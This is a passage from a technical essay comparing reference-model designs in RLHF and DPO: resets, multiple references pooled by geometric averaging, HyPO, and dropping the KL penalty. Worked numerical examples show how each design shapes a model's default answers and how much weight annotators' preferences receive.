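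The explanation concerns how training proceeds rather than where it ends. Reward models are often inaccurate at sharp peaks, where a small change in the policy would lose much of the reward. In each round, the reward rises quickly and then levels off, and further training moves the policy into a flatter region where the reward model is more accurate. After the reset, the penalty keeps the next round close to that region, whereas a weaker penalty without a reset would still pull the policy towards the original model.

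The supporting theory assumes continuous actions, but text is discrete. A flat region can also be wrong, and resets require many more training steps. On a general instruction-following dataset, resets did slightly better than a fixed reference for one model size and worse for two others.

Moving the reference also changes what determines the default. After several rounds, the default mostly reflects what the reward model scored highly in earlier rounds and the developer's schedule for resetting the reference.

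### Several references at once

A developer who doesn't want one model to set the default can penalise distance from several. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the first exact solution under the reverse KL. With references π₁ to π_K and weights α_i that add up to 1, taking logarithms shows that

Σ_i α_i·KL(π‖π_i) = KL(π‖π̃) − log Σ_y Π_i π_i(y)^α_i,

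where π̃ is the weighted geometric average of the references, rescaled to sum to 1. The last term doesn't depend on π, so the optimum is the usual tilted policy with π̃ as the reference.

Of the two equally fluent SFT models introduced at the start, one favours A over C by 14 to 1 and the other favours C over A by the same ratio. Pooling them with equal weights gives a reference of (0.30, 0.40, 0.30), and at β = 1 the policy becomes (0.08, 0.30, 0.61). The probabilities of A and C no longer depend on which model the developer happened to own. But B now has the highest probability in the pooled reference, although each model gives it only 25%, because neither model gives it a very low probability.

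The paper presents multiple references as a way to broaden perspectives and reduce bias. Under the reverse KL, they can do the opposite, because the references are combined by a geometric average, which one very low probability can dominate. Suppose a model trained on one community's writing gives a phrasing a probability of 30%, while a general model gives it one in a million. An equal-weight pool gives it 0.07%. An earlier approximation, which the paper replaces, uses a harmonic average and gives it about two in a million. A community therefore gains little from having its own model in the pool if the other models almost never write the way it does.

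The forward KL instead leads to an arithmetic average, which gives the phrasing 15%. A developer who wants to represent several groups should therefore use the forward KL or average the models before training.

Choosing the weights is as much a normative choice as choosing the models. If five models are trained on largely the same web text, weighting them equally counts that text's writers several times rather than representing five populations equally.

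Developers can also sharpen a single reference by raising its probabilities to a power and rescaling. Mittal and colleagues tested the extreme case, rewarding responses only for their likelihood under the base model. Their results suggest that full deference to the base model is a poor default. On competition-style mathematics problems, a Qwen model's accuracy peaked at about 64% and then fell to 20%, compared with 67% for a model rewarded for correct answers. The policy drifted towards high-likelihood responses, which tend to be short.

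### When the reference disagrees with the annotators

Yuan and colleagues keep a single reference but limit when it affects training. They start from a flaw in DPO that they call premature satisfaction. DPO can give a pair little weight before the policy favours the preferred response. Suppose the reference favours a rejected response over the preferred one by e³, or about 20 to 1, and training has reduced this to e, or about 2.7 to 1. The policy still favours the rejected response, but it has improved so much on the reference that, at β = 1, DPO gives the pair a weight of only 0.12 out of a possible 1.

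Their correction, HyPO, replaces the reference's log-odds for the preferred response with zero whenever they are negative. In this example, the weight rises to 0.73. If the reference favours the preferred response, HyPO is identical to DPO. In their tests on two instruction-following benchmarks, HyPO's average relative improvement over DPO's scores was 41%.

Better references don't remove the need for such a correction. On a standard preference dataset, even a Llama model already trained with SimPO gave the rejected response a higher probability in about 45% of pairs. Some of these cases reflect length rather than quality, since a longer response is usually less probable whatever it contains.

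HyPO counts the reference only when it favors the response an annotator chose, and otherwise treats it as neutral. It does this separately for each vote, so when annotators disagree, the reference can count for some votes and not others. For example, if 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B, and the reference produces A 10% of the time and B 90%, HyPO treats the reference as neutral for votes for A but counts it for votes for B. With β = 0.1, the loss is then smallest when the policy produces A 96% of the time, compared with 86% under DPO.

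### Comparing the options

With a learned reward, dropping the KL penalty gives the least protection against reward errors. On the instruction-following dataset, a 3-billion-parameter model trained without the penalty won 44% of comparisons, compared with 53% for one trained with a fixed reference. A third method won 59% by replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on large gradients, which is meant to steer training away from sharp peaks in the reward. Guarding against a wrong reward may therefore not require staying close to any reference model. HyPO also gives up some protection, because it ignores the reference exactly when the reference contradicts a vote, and some of those votes are mistakes.

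A fixed reference with a published β makes accountability easier, because outsiders with access to both models can calculate how much the default counted for any response. A pool of references with published weights is almost as open, and people could argue about the weights. If the reference is reset during training, outsiders need a record of every intermediate model. Without any penalty, the starting model may still influence which of several equally good answers is chosen, but no number measures that influence, and a developer can truthfully say that the objective contains no default.

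The 60/40 example is the easiest place to compare how much room each ideal optimum leaves for people's preferences. The table shows how often each one gives the majority's response at β = 0.1.

| Design | Reference 10/90 | Reference 90/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 86% | 99.8% |
| HyPO | 96% | 99.5% |
| No reference in the loss | 98% | 98% |
| Both references, equally weighted | 98% | 98% |
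| Two rounds with a reset | 99.7% | 99.997% |

Dropping the reference or pooling opposite ones makes the result independent of the developer's SFT model. Resetting the reference reduces the effect of the starting point by amplifying the votes. None of these designs brings the policy near 60%, and all of them give the minority less than the 14% it gets with a fixed 10/90 reference. Most of that 14% comes from the reference model happening to favor the minority. If it had favored the majority instead, the minority would get 0.2%.
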